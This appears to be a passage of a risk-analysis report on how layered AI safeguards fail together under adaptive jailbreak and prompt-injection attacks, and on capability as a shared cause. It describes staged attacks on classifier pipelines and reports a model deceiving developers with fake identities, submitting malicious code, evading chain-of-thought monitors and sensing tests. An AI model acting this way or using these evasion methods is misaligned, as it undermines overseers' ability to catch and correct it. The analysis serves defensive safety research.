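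Finding a match in an inventory is stronger evidence that safeguards are dependent than finding none is that they are independent. He and Yu prove that adding a newly discovered shared cause to their model never raises the number of separate faults needed to defeat a group of reviewers, and can lower it. An incomplete inventory therefore tends to make safeguards look more independent than they are. Suppliers who keep their data secret could still name the model that labelled it. For GLiGuard and PolyGuard, that entry would be enough to reveal their connection through GPT-4.

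## Attackers who adapt to every layer

Poisoned data and faulty software weaken several safeguards from inside a product. An attacker can weaken them from outside by choosing their inputs. A miss probability of 0.05 for the input classifier means that it let through 5% of the harmful requests in some test set. Attackers can send requests unlike those in the test set and keep trying until something gets through. The attacker is then a common cause of misses in several layers, even if those layers share no weights, training data or software.

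### Averages and worst cases

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, applied the theory of varying difficulty to intrusion detection systems, which watch computers and networks for signs of an attack. For each possible attack x, system A has a probability θA(x) of missing it, and system B has a probability θB(x). If P(x) is the probability that the next attack is x, and the two systems fail independently on any given attack, then

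P(both miss) = sum over all attacks x of P(x) × θA(x) × θB(x).

As in Littlewood and Miller's model of software, the probability that both systems miss an attack equals the product of their average miss rates plus the covariance of the two difficulties, θA(x) and θB(x). In security, though, the attackers control P(x), the probability of each attack x. An attacker who knows the weak points of both systems can always send the attack with the largest θA(x) × θB(x), so the average in the formula becomes a maximum.

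Suppose both classifiers in the running example always miss requests in one unusual format, which makes up one in 10,000 test requests. The format adds only about 0.0001 to the measured joint miss rate, and a test set of 1,000 requests would probably not contain it. But an attacker who discovers the format gets past both classifiers every time.

Designers can also use the formula to choose layers. Suppose half of harmful requests are of one type and half of another. The input classifier misses 9% of the first type and 1% of the second, and the output classifier does the reverse, so each misses 5% overall. If their misses are independent within each type, 0.09% of harmful requests get past both, less than the 0.25% that multiplying the overall rates would give, and an attacker gains nothing by switching types. Littlewood and Strigini call this "tailored diversity" and recommend measuring detection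 separately for each type of attack. The attacker can still look for an unusually effective request within a type, or for one that combines features of both.

### Four thousand tries or fifty

The three automated layers in the running example are the input classifier (miss probability 0.05), the assistant's refusal (0.10) and the output classifier (0.05). Suppose an attacker sends a fresh request each time and learns nothing from the failures. If the layers miss independently, each request gets past all three with probability 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.00025, so the attacker needs 4,000 tries on average.

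Now suppose the attacker can see which layer blocked a request and can keep whatever got past one layer while working on the next. Getting past the input classifier takes about 20 tries, the assistant about 10 and the output classifier about 20, or about 50 in all. Running the layers in sequence doesn't change this total, because the attacker can solve them in the same order.

Littlewood and Strigini discuss a similar contrast with redundant servers. The attacker's effort grows in proportion to the number of servers if each has a separate password to guess, but extra servers add almost no effort if they all have the same hidden way in. The table applies this contrast to the three layers and to a stack with a fourth layer whose miss rate is also 0.05.

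| What the attacker can do | Average tries, three layers | Average tries, four layers |
|---|---|---|
| Send fresh requests and learn nothing | 4,000 | 80,000 |
| Work on each layer separately and combine the results | 50 | 70 |
| Exploit one weakness that all the layers share | 20 | 20 |

The last row assumes that whatever gets past one of the 0.05 layers gets past the others too. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* cites work on combined classifiers by Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010 and 2014) for the claim that an attacker who targets a property the classifiers share defeats all of them with the effort needed to defeat one.

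The figure of 4,000 is too high if some requests are hard for every layer. In the earlier example, where the same tenth of requests was hard for all the safeguards, the three automated layers together missed about 1.4% of requests, so an attacker sending ordinary requests at random would need only about 73 tries. The figure of 4,000 is too low for an attacker who needs an answer to one particular request that the layers recognise easily.

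The figure of 50 is too low if the attacker can't tell which layer blocked a request, if the developer changes a layer while the attacker is still working on the others, or if the partial solutions interfere with each other. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* explains why they might interfere. Fluent writing can get past a filter that looks for odd text, but not a guard model that judges meaning. Even if every layer falls to an attack designed for it, very few prompts may get past all the layers at once. Testers therefore have to attack the assembled stack to measure how well it resists attacks.

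### From one attempt to a campaign

The running example's 0.00005 is the chance that a single request gets past all four safeguards, including the reviewer. Over 10,000 independent tries, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.00005)^10,000 = 0.39.

An analyst who enters 0.00005 as the probability that such an attacker succeeds underestimates it by a factor of nearly 8,000. The tree should include the number of tries as well as the miss probabilities.

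Independence between tries is a separate assumption from independence between layers. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) starts by giving each prompt its own probability p of getting a safe answer. The chance of at least one unsafe answer in k tries on that prompt is 1 − p^k, and the overall success rate is the average of this over all prompts. Suppose that one request in a thousand gets past the safeguards 5% of the time and that the rest never do. The average success rate per attempt is 0.00005. An attacker who sends the same randomly chosen request 10,000 times has only a 0.1% chance of success, because that request is almost certainly one that never gets through. An attacker who can switch to a different random request each time has a 39% chance.

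*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) assumes that the success rates of different requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of requests still unbroken after N tries then falls roughly as a power of N. If the exponent is 0.5, making a hundred times as many tries cuts that share to a tenth. The exponent depends on how many requests are nearly impossible to break.

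Published tests of prompt injection show this slower growth. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. VentureBeat reports tests from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its graphical interface. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes figures for a newer model. The last column shows the results expected if attempts were independent and had the same single-attempt success rate.

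| Model | Success on one attempt | Success after several attempts | If tries were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

The tests differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the models. With added safeguards, the attack success rate against Opus 4.6 after 200 attempts was 57.1%, more than three times the single-attempt rate without those safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts without added safeguards.

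Counting successful campaigns also leaves out what happens afterwards. Littlewood and Strigini separate the time until someone first finds a security hole from the period when intruders may exploit it heavily before the owner fixes it. Universal jailbreaks work on almost any harmful request. If someone publishes one, and 1% of the year's million harmful requests use it before the developer responds, 10,000 get past the layers it defeats, compared with 50 successes a year in the original calculation.

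### A staged attack on a layered pipeline

*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker can defeat layers one at a time. The researchers, from FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute, put one classifier in front of an open model, Qwen3-14B, and another behind it. They set the classifiers so that the pipeline refused 15% of harmless requests, a rate they consider impractical for most products and favourable to the defender. On a set of clearly dangerous requests, the strongest existing attack they tried had a 0% success rate against their best pipeline. A staged attack, which dealt with the components separately and then combined the results, succeeded on 71% of those requests.

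That attack depended on knowing which component had blocked a request. The researchers developed a second version on a stand-in pipeline with a different base model, and it succeeded on 33% of requests to the target. This was close to an attack with no access to the target, but to save time they used the target's individual classifiers to choose the most promising candidates.

The results only partly support the 50-try calculation. The partial solutions combined, but imperfectly. Against the model without classifiers, the staged attack did worse than the simpler attack it was built on, because the added parts interfered with the request. The four combinations the researchers tested in full also varied in how well they worked. The attacks also took far more effort than 50 tries. The 71% attack used 507 hours of computing on high-end chips, and the version built on the stand-in used 15 hours.

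In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, the UK AI Security Institute describes its automated attack on classifiers that protect commercial models. People had previously spent more than 3,700 hours trying to get past Anthropic's classifiers, with only one fully successful attack. The only feedback the automated attack received was whether an input was blocked. It took about 660,000 queries and $330 against Anthropic's system, and about 800,000 queries and $210 against the input classifier for OpenAI's GPT-5. On questions not used in the search for the attack, the average score for harmful detail in the answers from Anthropic's system rose from 0% to 25.5%, and to 68% with basic additional prompting. For GPT-5, the average score was 75.6%.

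The Institute attacked the classifiers separately from the assistant. It got past the assistant's refusals with a basic jailbreak that a person had found, and says that such jailbreaks are much easier to develop than attacks on the classifiers. A tree that multiplied the two miss rates would count the refusals as extra protection for the classifiers, even though the refusals were much easier to get past. But the 660,000 queries are also a reason not to read too much into the 50 tries, since a classifier that misses 5% of a test set may miss almost none of the requests an attacker cares about. The project took months of research, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack even with the Institute's help.

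### Published scores under adaptive testing

Developers often test a defence on a fixed list of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. One defence marks the trusted text with special symbols, and another repeats the user's request after any untrusted text. A benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two, but the adapted attacks did so over 95% of the time against both. Against a model trained to resist prompt injection, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%.

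Nasr and colleagues also tested four detectors that screen text for injections. Three let through more than 90% of the adapted attacks, and the fourth let through 71%. Combining several detectors did not stop the attacks. Three of the four are small language classifiers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks, so they probably share weaknesses. Participants in a competition with over 500 people got past every defence they faced. On a selected set of scenarios, they collectively succeeded every time, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

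These percentages shouldn't replace the old ones in a harm tree. An analyst who changed each classifier's 0.05 to 0.90 and then multiplied by a million requests would confuse attempts with campaigns, because 90% is the share of scenarios that a well-resourced attacker eventually broke. In the detector tests, the attacker could also see the detector's confidence score, which few products reveal. Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as a limited defence because they block some unsophisticated attacks. The miss rate on a fixed test set may be about right for users who try a few known tricks and give up. An analyst could use it for them and estimate a success rate per campaign for determined attackers.

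*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds to make models reveal secrets. It made more than 20,000 attacks on nine defence configurations, and every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only kind of defence that held was a filter in ordinary application code, which checked each answer before the user saw it and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. A developer protecting a secret knows what the filter has to look for, but attack code can take countless forms, so a fixed rule would be much less useful as the running example's output classifier.

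Other evidence suggests that models are becoming harder to attack. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no injection succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, according to Anthropic. If those scenarios were a random sample, the true success rate could still be about 2%, and attackers don't choose scenarios at random. Computer Weekly reports that over several generations of models, the time the UK AI Security Institute needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours, but the institute could still bypass every system it tested.

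### Raising the cost of an attack

A developer can make each try take more resources or reveal less. McKenzie and colleagues recommend making all refusals look alike, whether from a classifier or the assistant, and running every layer even after one has flagged a request, so that the response time doesn't reveal which layer flagged it. An attacker who learns only whether the whole stack let a request through is closer to the 4,000-try case. Hiding which layer blocked a request would not stop an attack developed on a stand-in pipeline.

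Rate limits delay attackers who need many tries much more than those who need few. With a limit of 100 requests a day, 4,000 tries take 40 days but 50 tries take half a day. The Institute's attack, which used 660,000 queries, would take about 18 years on one account. An attacker can open more accounts, so the limit works only as well as the checks on who opens them.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could measure how much time attackers need to get past safeguards. The developer pays a red team to try, and records how many harmful requests each member fulfils against the time spent. The red team's accounts stay open during the test, but whenever the product would have banned someone, the developer adds to that person's recorded time. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new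 account despite identity checks. The developer then compares the total with estimates of how much time people who want to cause harm would be willing to spend. In a harm tree, the probability that the safeguards miss an attack then rises with the attacker's effort instead of being fixed.

Adding the delay from bans to the time spent on jailbreaks can hide a dependence between the two. In this design, bans follow repeated requests that the classifiers flag as suspicious, so a request the classifiers miss doesn't count towards a ban either. Someone searching for a jailbreak risks a ban because most tries fail, but someone who obtains a finished jailbreak may never be banned. Clymer and colleagues include other measures against this, such as paying people to report jailbreaks and updating the models every 24 hours.

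The UK AI Security Institute ran its attack on accounts exempt from bans, and notes that the repeated flags would probably have got an ordinary account banned. It recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many requests, since a defence that checks each exchange separately cannot detect an attacker's repeated attempts. This monitoring complements the classifiers because an attack that needs many queries to get past them is easier to spot.

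An attacker who has a copy of a layer can search for ways past it without sending the product anything. McKenzie and colleagues advise developers to restrict access to their guard models and to avoid releasing similar models. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s new safety tools*, reported that experts disagreed about the effects of OpenAI publishing the weights of two guard models. David Krueger of the research institute Mila said this would make it easier to develop ways around those guards and similar ones. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute expected some short-term harm but stronger defences in the long run. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative thought determined attackers would succeed anyway, so publishing the guards was worthwhile for developers who need protection from everyone else.

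If a company uses a published guard model unchanged as its input classifier, attackers can run the same model on their own computers, where no rate limit, ban or monitor applies. They can search there for requests the model misses and send only those to the product.

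## Model capability as a cause that moves many probabilities at once

Someone can use an AI model to search for requests that a guard misses, and a more capable model will find them sooner. It may also write better attack code, carry out more of the attack without help, find ways round restrictions, and do more of its work without writing down reasoning that a monitor could read. A harm tree may list each of these as a separate basic event, but they all depend partly on how capable the model is.

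Capability is a latent variable, meaning that nobody observes it directly but it affects things people can measure. Analysts are uncertain about the capability of even a released model, because tests show only what the testers managed to get out of it, and they are more uncertain about the next model.

### Five steps and two levels

Suppose a harm requires five steps, and an analyst is unsure how capable the next model will be. Each step succeeds with probability 0.1 at a lower capability level and 0.5 at a higher one. The analyst gives the lower level a probability of 0.8 and the higher one 0.2. The average probability for each step is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18, and multiplying the five averages gives 0.18⁵, or about 0.00019.

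But the model has the same level at every step. The correct calculation works out the whole chain at each level and then averages:

0.8 × 0.1⁵ + 0.2 × 0.5⁵ = 0.000008 + 0.00625 ≈ 0.0063.

This is about 33 times larger. The higher level accounts for 99.9% of it, although the analyst thinks that level is only a quarter as likely as the lower one. The error also grows quickly with the length of the chain, from a factor of 1.8 with two steps to more than 5,000 with ten.

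The general rule concerns steps whose probabilities p₁(c), p₂(c) and so on depend on a capability level c. If none of them ever falls as c rises, and the steps are independent once c is fixed, then

average of [p₁(c) × p₂(c) × … × pₙ(c)] ≥ (average of p₁) × (average of p₂) × … × (average of pₙ).

To see why, take two steps and draw two capability levels, c and d, independently at random. The product (p₁(c) − p₁(d)) × (p₂(c) − p₂(d)) is never negative, because both probabilities rise with capability and so the two differences never have opposite signs. Multiplying out and averaging gives twice the average of p₁p₂ minus twice the product of the averages, so the average of p₁p₂ is at least the product of the averages. The gap between them is the covariance of p₁ and p₂, as it was when the hidden quantity was the difficulty of an input. For a third step, treat p₁p₂ as the probability of a single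 step, which also rises with c, and repeat the argument.

The rule also holds if every probability falls as capability rises. When some rise and others fall, the product of averages can be too high or too low.

The 0.0063 is an average that reflects the analyst's uncertainty about the model's capability level. The true success rate is either one in 100,000 or about three in a hundred, and the level stays the same across repeated attempts. If 100 attackers each try once and their outcomes are otherwise independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.1% at the lower level and 96% at the higher, which averages to 19%. Using 0.0063 for each attacker and treating the attempts as independent would give 47%. Ignoring the shared level therefore underestimates the chance that a single attempt gets through the whole chain, but overestimates the chance that at least one of many attempts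 succeeds.

### Evidence for one main factor

Dividing capability into two levels is a simplification, and so is measuring it with a single number. Factor analysis can test whether a single number is adequate by looking for a few hidden quantities that would account for most of the differences in many models' scores on many tests. In a 2024 paper on what they called safetywashing, Richard Ren and colleagues used a related method and found that one component explained about three quarters of the variation in scores on capability benchmarks. Scores on many tests presented as measures of safety rose with the same component.

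Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives each model one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch assigns every benchmark a difficulty and every model a capability, then predicts scores from the two. This method assumes a single factor, so it can't prove that one exists. But it would fit the scores badly if models that did well on some tests usually did badly on others. When Epoch looked for a second factor, it found a smaller one that separated models good at acting as agents from models good at vision and mathematics.

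Models' hacking and programming abilities have also risen together over time. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, success on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025. Over two years, success on hour-long software tasks rose from below 5% to more than 40%. Steps in a harm tree that need hacking and steps that need programming therefore become easier together, whether one underlying ability explains the gains or developers simply improved several abilities at once.

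In Murray and colleagues' cyber risk models, better AI raised all four factors, from the number of attackers to the damage, and no single factor accounted for most of the increase. Total risk was above the no-AI baseline in seven of the nine scenarios with the AI systems of the time. It was significantly higher again for a system that could do every task in the two benchmarks. If expected harm is the product of four factors and each rises by half, expected harm grows about fivefold.

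### One release: GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests on an unreleased model called Astra, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking ability. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), this level means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its protections against people misusing the model and against the model taking harmful actions nobody asked for. Misuse and unrequested harmful actions are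 separate branches of a harm tree, and the same hacking ability raises probabilities in both.

The table compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The first two rows are tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), described in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The other rows come from the system card, which also includes results from outside testers.

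| What the test measured | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Effect on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking over a hardened simulated company network without help | No run | Every completed run | Higher |
| Completing an unrequested attack through other people's software, in simulation | 6.3% of runs | 29.2% of runs | Higher |
| Length of maths problem solved half the time without written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes | Higher, because a monitor has less to read |
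| Working around a warning or access restriction | 64% of runs | 19% of runs | Lower |
| Attacking a planted decoy system during a very hard task | 55.4% of runs | None | Lower |
| Obeying a planted instruction within 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% | Lower |

The first row is the strongest evidence of a jump. AISI built the network, called Zero Energy, without planting a route through it, so the models had to find their own. The later GPT-6.2 Astra also succeeded every time, and its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, down from 42.6 hours and $429. Cheaper runs let an attacker make more attempts, so capability raises both the number of attempts and the chance that each one works. However, AISI switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security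 Centre warned in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

In the second test, AISI gave models hard hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other language models simulated everything the tested model did, so no real system was at risk. Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and submitted malicious code to their projects. The older GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack. OpenAI gives a lower figure for Astra in AISI's test, 60 of 499 runs (12%), probably from a different version of the experiment. When AISI's instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, the count fell to 2 in 500. The probability of a basic event such as "the model attacks something out of bounds" can therefore change thirtyfold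 with the wording of a task, as much as it does with many changes of model.

The third row shows the most direct link between a risk step and a safeguard. Many developers use monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. A model that can do more without written reasoning gives the monitor less evidence. OpenAI reports that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about misbehaviour than Sol's and that Astra can control what it writes much better, especially when told to. This control grew during training, and OpenAI found that it correlated with the ability to work without written reasoning. Monitors with access to both the model's actions and its reasoning did much better than those with access only to its reasoning, but still missed some cases.

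A monitor that misses more attacks as the attacker becomes more capable acts like another step in the chain. If it misses 10% of attacks at the lower capability level in the five-step example and 50% at the higher one, the probability that all five steps succeed and the monitor misses them is 0.0031. Multiplying the six average probabilities gives 0.000034, which is about 92 times too low.

The last three rows show the opposite trend. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from its employees, OpenAI also counted 34 serious cases of misbehaviour by Astra and 73 by Sol. OpenAI built the warning test after training Astra, so Astra could not have practised on it. These results are the best evidence that a more capable model can also be more obedient.

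But capability also affects the tests. In that simulation, Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. OpenAI removed the cases where either model had voiced suspicion and still found fewer serious flags for Astra, but this check works only if models write their suspicions down. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found signs of suspicion in about half of Astra's runs at the highest reasoning setting. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence in either direction. The estimate for "the model misbehaves" may therefore be least reliable for the models that could do the most damage.

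### Evidence against a single dial

Astra's abilities didn't all improve by the same amount. In the security company Irregular's tests of individual skills, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, success at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities rose from 85% for Sol to 100% for Astra, while success at evading detection rose only from 51% to 52%. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. An analyst who raised the probability of every step after the Zero Energy result would have raised "avoids detection" without evidence.

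The error from multiplying averages is smaller, but not zero, when capability affects the steps unevenly. If one of the five steps stays at 0.18 whatever the model's capability level, the correct probability is 0.0023, which is still 12 times the product of the averages.

Some steps may depend on things that a language model can't supply. In a randomised trial published in 2026, Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues gave 153 laboratory novices tasks similar to those needed to make a virus. Some could use mid-2025 language models, and the others had only the internet. In the language-model group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference that was not statistically significant. These percentages represent about four and five people, so the trial could have missed a moderate effect. The language-model group did better on four of the five individual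 tasks, though again not significantly.

The trial contrasts with the claim by the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology that AI systems were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously beyond their reach. It also used models about a year older than Astra. OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology as a precaution, based mostly on written questions about laboratory problems, and says that new laboratory studies may change this. In a tree for a biological attack, capability should probably change the probabilities of the planning steps much more than those of the steps that depend on hands-on skill.

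Better models can also make better safeguards. AISI took about 40 times longer to find universal jailbreaks in a newer generation of models, according to the department. In OpenAI's automated tests, the success rate of attacks using instructions planted in web pages and documents fell from 3.77% for Sol to 0.21% for Astra.

This can be added to the five-step example as a guard that misses 0.30 of attacks at the lower level but only 0.05 at the higher one, for an average of 0.25. The correct probability that the attack gets past the guard and succeeds is

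0.8 × 0.1⁵ × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.5⁵ × 0.05 ≈ 0.00031.

Correcting the five steps but using the guard's average miss rate would give 0.0016, which is five times too high. Multiplying all six averages would give 0.000047, which is nearly seven times too low. The benefit depends on the defender also having the newer model. A company still running last year's guard gets none of the improvement when an attacker switches to this year's model, and neither does a hospital whose network the attacker is trying to enter.

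### Estimates older than the model

Suppose analysts built the five-step tree when every available model was at the lower level. They gave each step a probability of 0.1, which made the overall probability 0.00001. A developer then releases a model at the higher level, and somebody publishes a test of the first step. The analysts raise that step to 0.5, leave the others alone, and get 0.00005. But the new model raises all five steps to 0.5, so the correct figure is 0.031, more than 600 times their new estimate. Each further step they update multiplies the estimate by five, so updating four of the five steps still gives only a fifth of the true risk.

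It is natural to update a tree one event at a time, because evidence about different steps arrives at different times. OpenAI published Astra's system card on 3 September 2026, AISI's full account of the simulated software attacks followed on 28 September, and the Zero Energy results came in December. An analyst who waited for a published number before changing each event's probability would have spent three months with a tree in which some probabilities described Sol and others described Astra.

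Forecasts of capability also go out of date quickly. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model can complete alone was doubling every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a revised estimate of 4.7 months from February 2026, and two later models beat both trends. The first estimate implies that this length grows about 2.8 times in a year, and the second about 5.9 times. AISI had also predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The National Cyber Security Centre has since advised organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as outdated.

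Murray and colleagues' method avoids part of this problem because a new model's benchmark score changes the whole tree at once, including steps nobody has retested. The method stops working once a model solves every benchmark task, because later models can't score any higher. It is also weakest near that point, since the experts disagreed more about the effects of AI that could solve the harder tasks. Jackson and colleagues note that existing cybersecurity frameworks can't model capabilities that change this fast.

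Irregular's result on evasion shows that it would also be a mistake to change every step's probability by the same factor after a model release. An analyst can instead ask the experts each question again, naming the new model, even where there is no new test. Alternatively, the analyst can make the capability level an event in the tree, which takes more work at the start but less after each release.

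### The dispute over multi-step arguments

People estimating a future that depends on capabilities nobody has seen face the same problem without any test results to correct them. The best-known case is a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, on whether AI that seeks power could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He broke the argument into six claims:

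- it becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI that plans and acts (65%);
- there are strong incentives to build it (80%);
- it is much harder to build a version with the right aims than one that merely looks attractive to use (40%);
- some such systems seek power in harmful ways (65%);
- this grows until humanity as a whole loses power (40%);
- that loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

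The product is about 5%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls the general error in such lists the multiple-stage fallacy. An author divides an event into stages, gives each a moderate probability without properly imagining a world in which the earlier stages have already happened, and ends up with a small number. Yudkowsky's example is a 2015 article in which Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave him about a 50% chance of clearing each, and arrived at a total near 2%. But a candidate who has cleared three hurdles is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, and so more likely to clear the fourth.

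The five-step example shows how large the adjustment can be.

| Step | Probability judged in isolation | Probability given that all earlier steps succeeded | Probability that the model is at the higher level, after this success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.999 |

Multiplying the third column gives the correct answer, 0.0063. After two successes, the higher capability level is much more likely than the lower one, and an estimator who keeps answering 0.18 has ignored this evidence about the model.

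Carlsmith stated each probability as conditional on the earlier claims, so multiplying them is valid. His critics argue that his later numbers are still too close to what someone would estimate without assuming the earlier claims were true. Raising the fourth probability to 80% and the fifth to 60% would nearly double the total, to about 9.5%. Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% in 2022.

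His method has a reasonable defence. Earlier steps can also make later ones less likely. If AI systems start seeking power in visible ways, governments and companies may react, which would make the problem less likely to grow until nobody can stop it. A person told to imagine that everything has gone wrong so far may also overestimate the chance of the next disaster, giving it 90% because the story is vivid. When the stages are listed, an author has to say which one they doubt, and a reader who disagrees can change its probability.

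The disagreement is therefore about what links the stages. Someone who thinks most of Carlsmith's claims share a single cause, such as very capable AI arriving sooner than developers can control it, should expect the later probabilities to rise steeply once the first few claims come true. Someone who expects people to respond to warnings should expect a smaller rise, or a fall at the fifth claim. Splitting the argument into more stages won't settle this, because each new stage needs another conditional estimate of the kind the two sides already disagree about.

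## Human reviewers who rely on AI tools

The reviewer is the only one of the four safeguards in the running example that isn't a model, and most of the calculations so far have assumed that the reviewer's 0.20 miss probability is independent of everything else. That assumption is reasonable for someone who reads every request and answer in full and relies on their own judgement. Few people could work that way on a product with millions of exchanges, so companies give reviewers AI tools. If a tool misses the same cases as the classifiers, the reviewer may miss them too.

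There are four ways an AI tool's mistake can lead a human reviewer to miss a harmful case. The tool may choose which cases the reviewer opens (triage). It may summarise each case, so the reviewer doesn't read the original. It may show a verdict beside the case, which the reviewer may adopt. Or the reviewer may paste the case into a chat assistant without telling anyone.

Outside triage, the main mechanism is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as people's tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting errors into errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person overlooks a problem because the tool didn't flag it.

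### Cases that never reach the reviewer

If triage software sets aside a harmful exchange as harmless, nobody opens it, so the probability that the reviewer misses it, given that the software did, is 1. The same was true for the reviewer who saw only flagged exchanges.

Suppose triage software wrongly sets aside 10% of harmful exchanges and the reviewer misses 20% of those it passes on. A harmful exchange gets through if either the software sets it aside or the reviewer misses it, so the two failures belong under an OR gate. The combined miss rate is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.28, which is worse than the 0.20 for a reviewer who reads everything. Putting the failures under an AND gate would wrongly give 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02. Triage saves labour, but it adds protection only if the smaller workload makes the reviewer more careful. If the reviewer's miss rate fell to 0.10, the combined rate would be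 0.19, about the same as without triage.

Tests of AI safeguards often stop when a case is referred to a person. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, five conclusions reversed depending on whether such a referral counted as a catch, and the study had no data on the people who would receive the referrals.

In a study of capsule endoscopy, in which a patient swallows a small camera, readers depended completely on software and still did much better with it. According to *Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy*, readers missed 211 of 1,550 lesions (13.6%) when they worked in the conventional way and 18 (1.16%) when software drew boxes around suspected lesions. But every lesion they recorded with the software's help was one it had boxed, so they also missed any lesion that the software had missed. The software's own miss rate can't have been above 1.16%. Multiplying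 that by the readers' 13.6%, as if the two were independent, gives a combined miss rate of at most 0.16%, about a seventh of the true figure. An analyst should credit the software with the improvement and give the reader no credit as a second layer.

### Summaries and assistants that nobody planned for

A reviewer who reads an AI summary can still open the original, so they depend only partly on the AI, but if the summary omits the harmful part, they have no reason to look further. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes a system in which AI agents describe code changes, link them to known issues and choose reviewers, and it explains how one error could spread. If an agent links a small visual change to an unrelated issue and the programmer approves the link without checking, later summaries describe the wrong problem and the system picks reviewers with the wrong expertise.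 This is an argument about a proposed design, and no experiment supports it. In a real case, METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis of the records played down an agent's deception.

People sometimes correct such mistakes later. The code-review proposal cites a study in which developers accepted AI suggestions easily but eventually kept only 52% of them. Later correction helps more in a software project than in the running example, where the attack code has already gone out by then.

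Unplanned use of assistants is hard to measure because nobody records it, but some estimates exist for scientific peer review. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites work by Russo Latona and colleagues, who estimated that reviewers had AI help with at least 15.8% of the reviews for ICLR 2024, a large machine-learning conference. Those reviews were slightly more lenient. Papers that received one were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted than similar papers that didn't. For borderline papers, the difference was 4.9 points. The researchers inferred AI use from the reviews, so they may have misclassified some.

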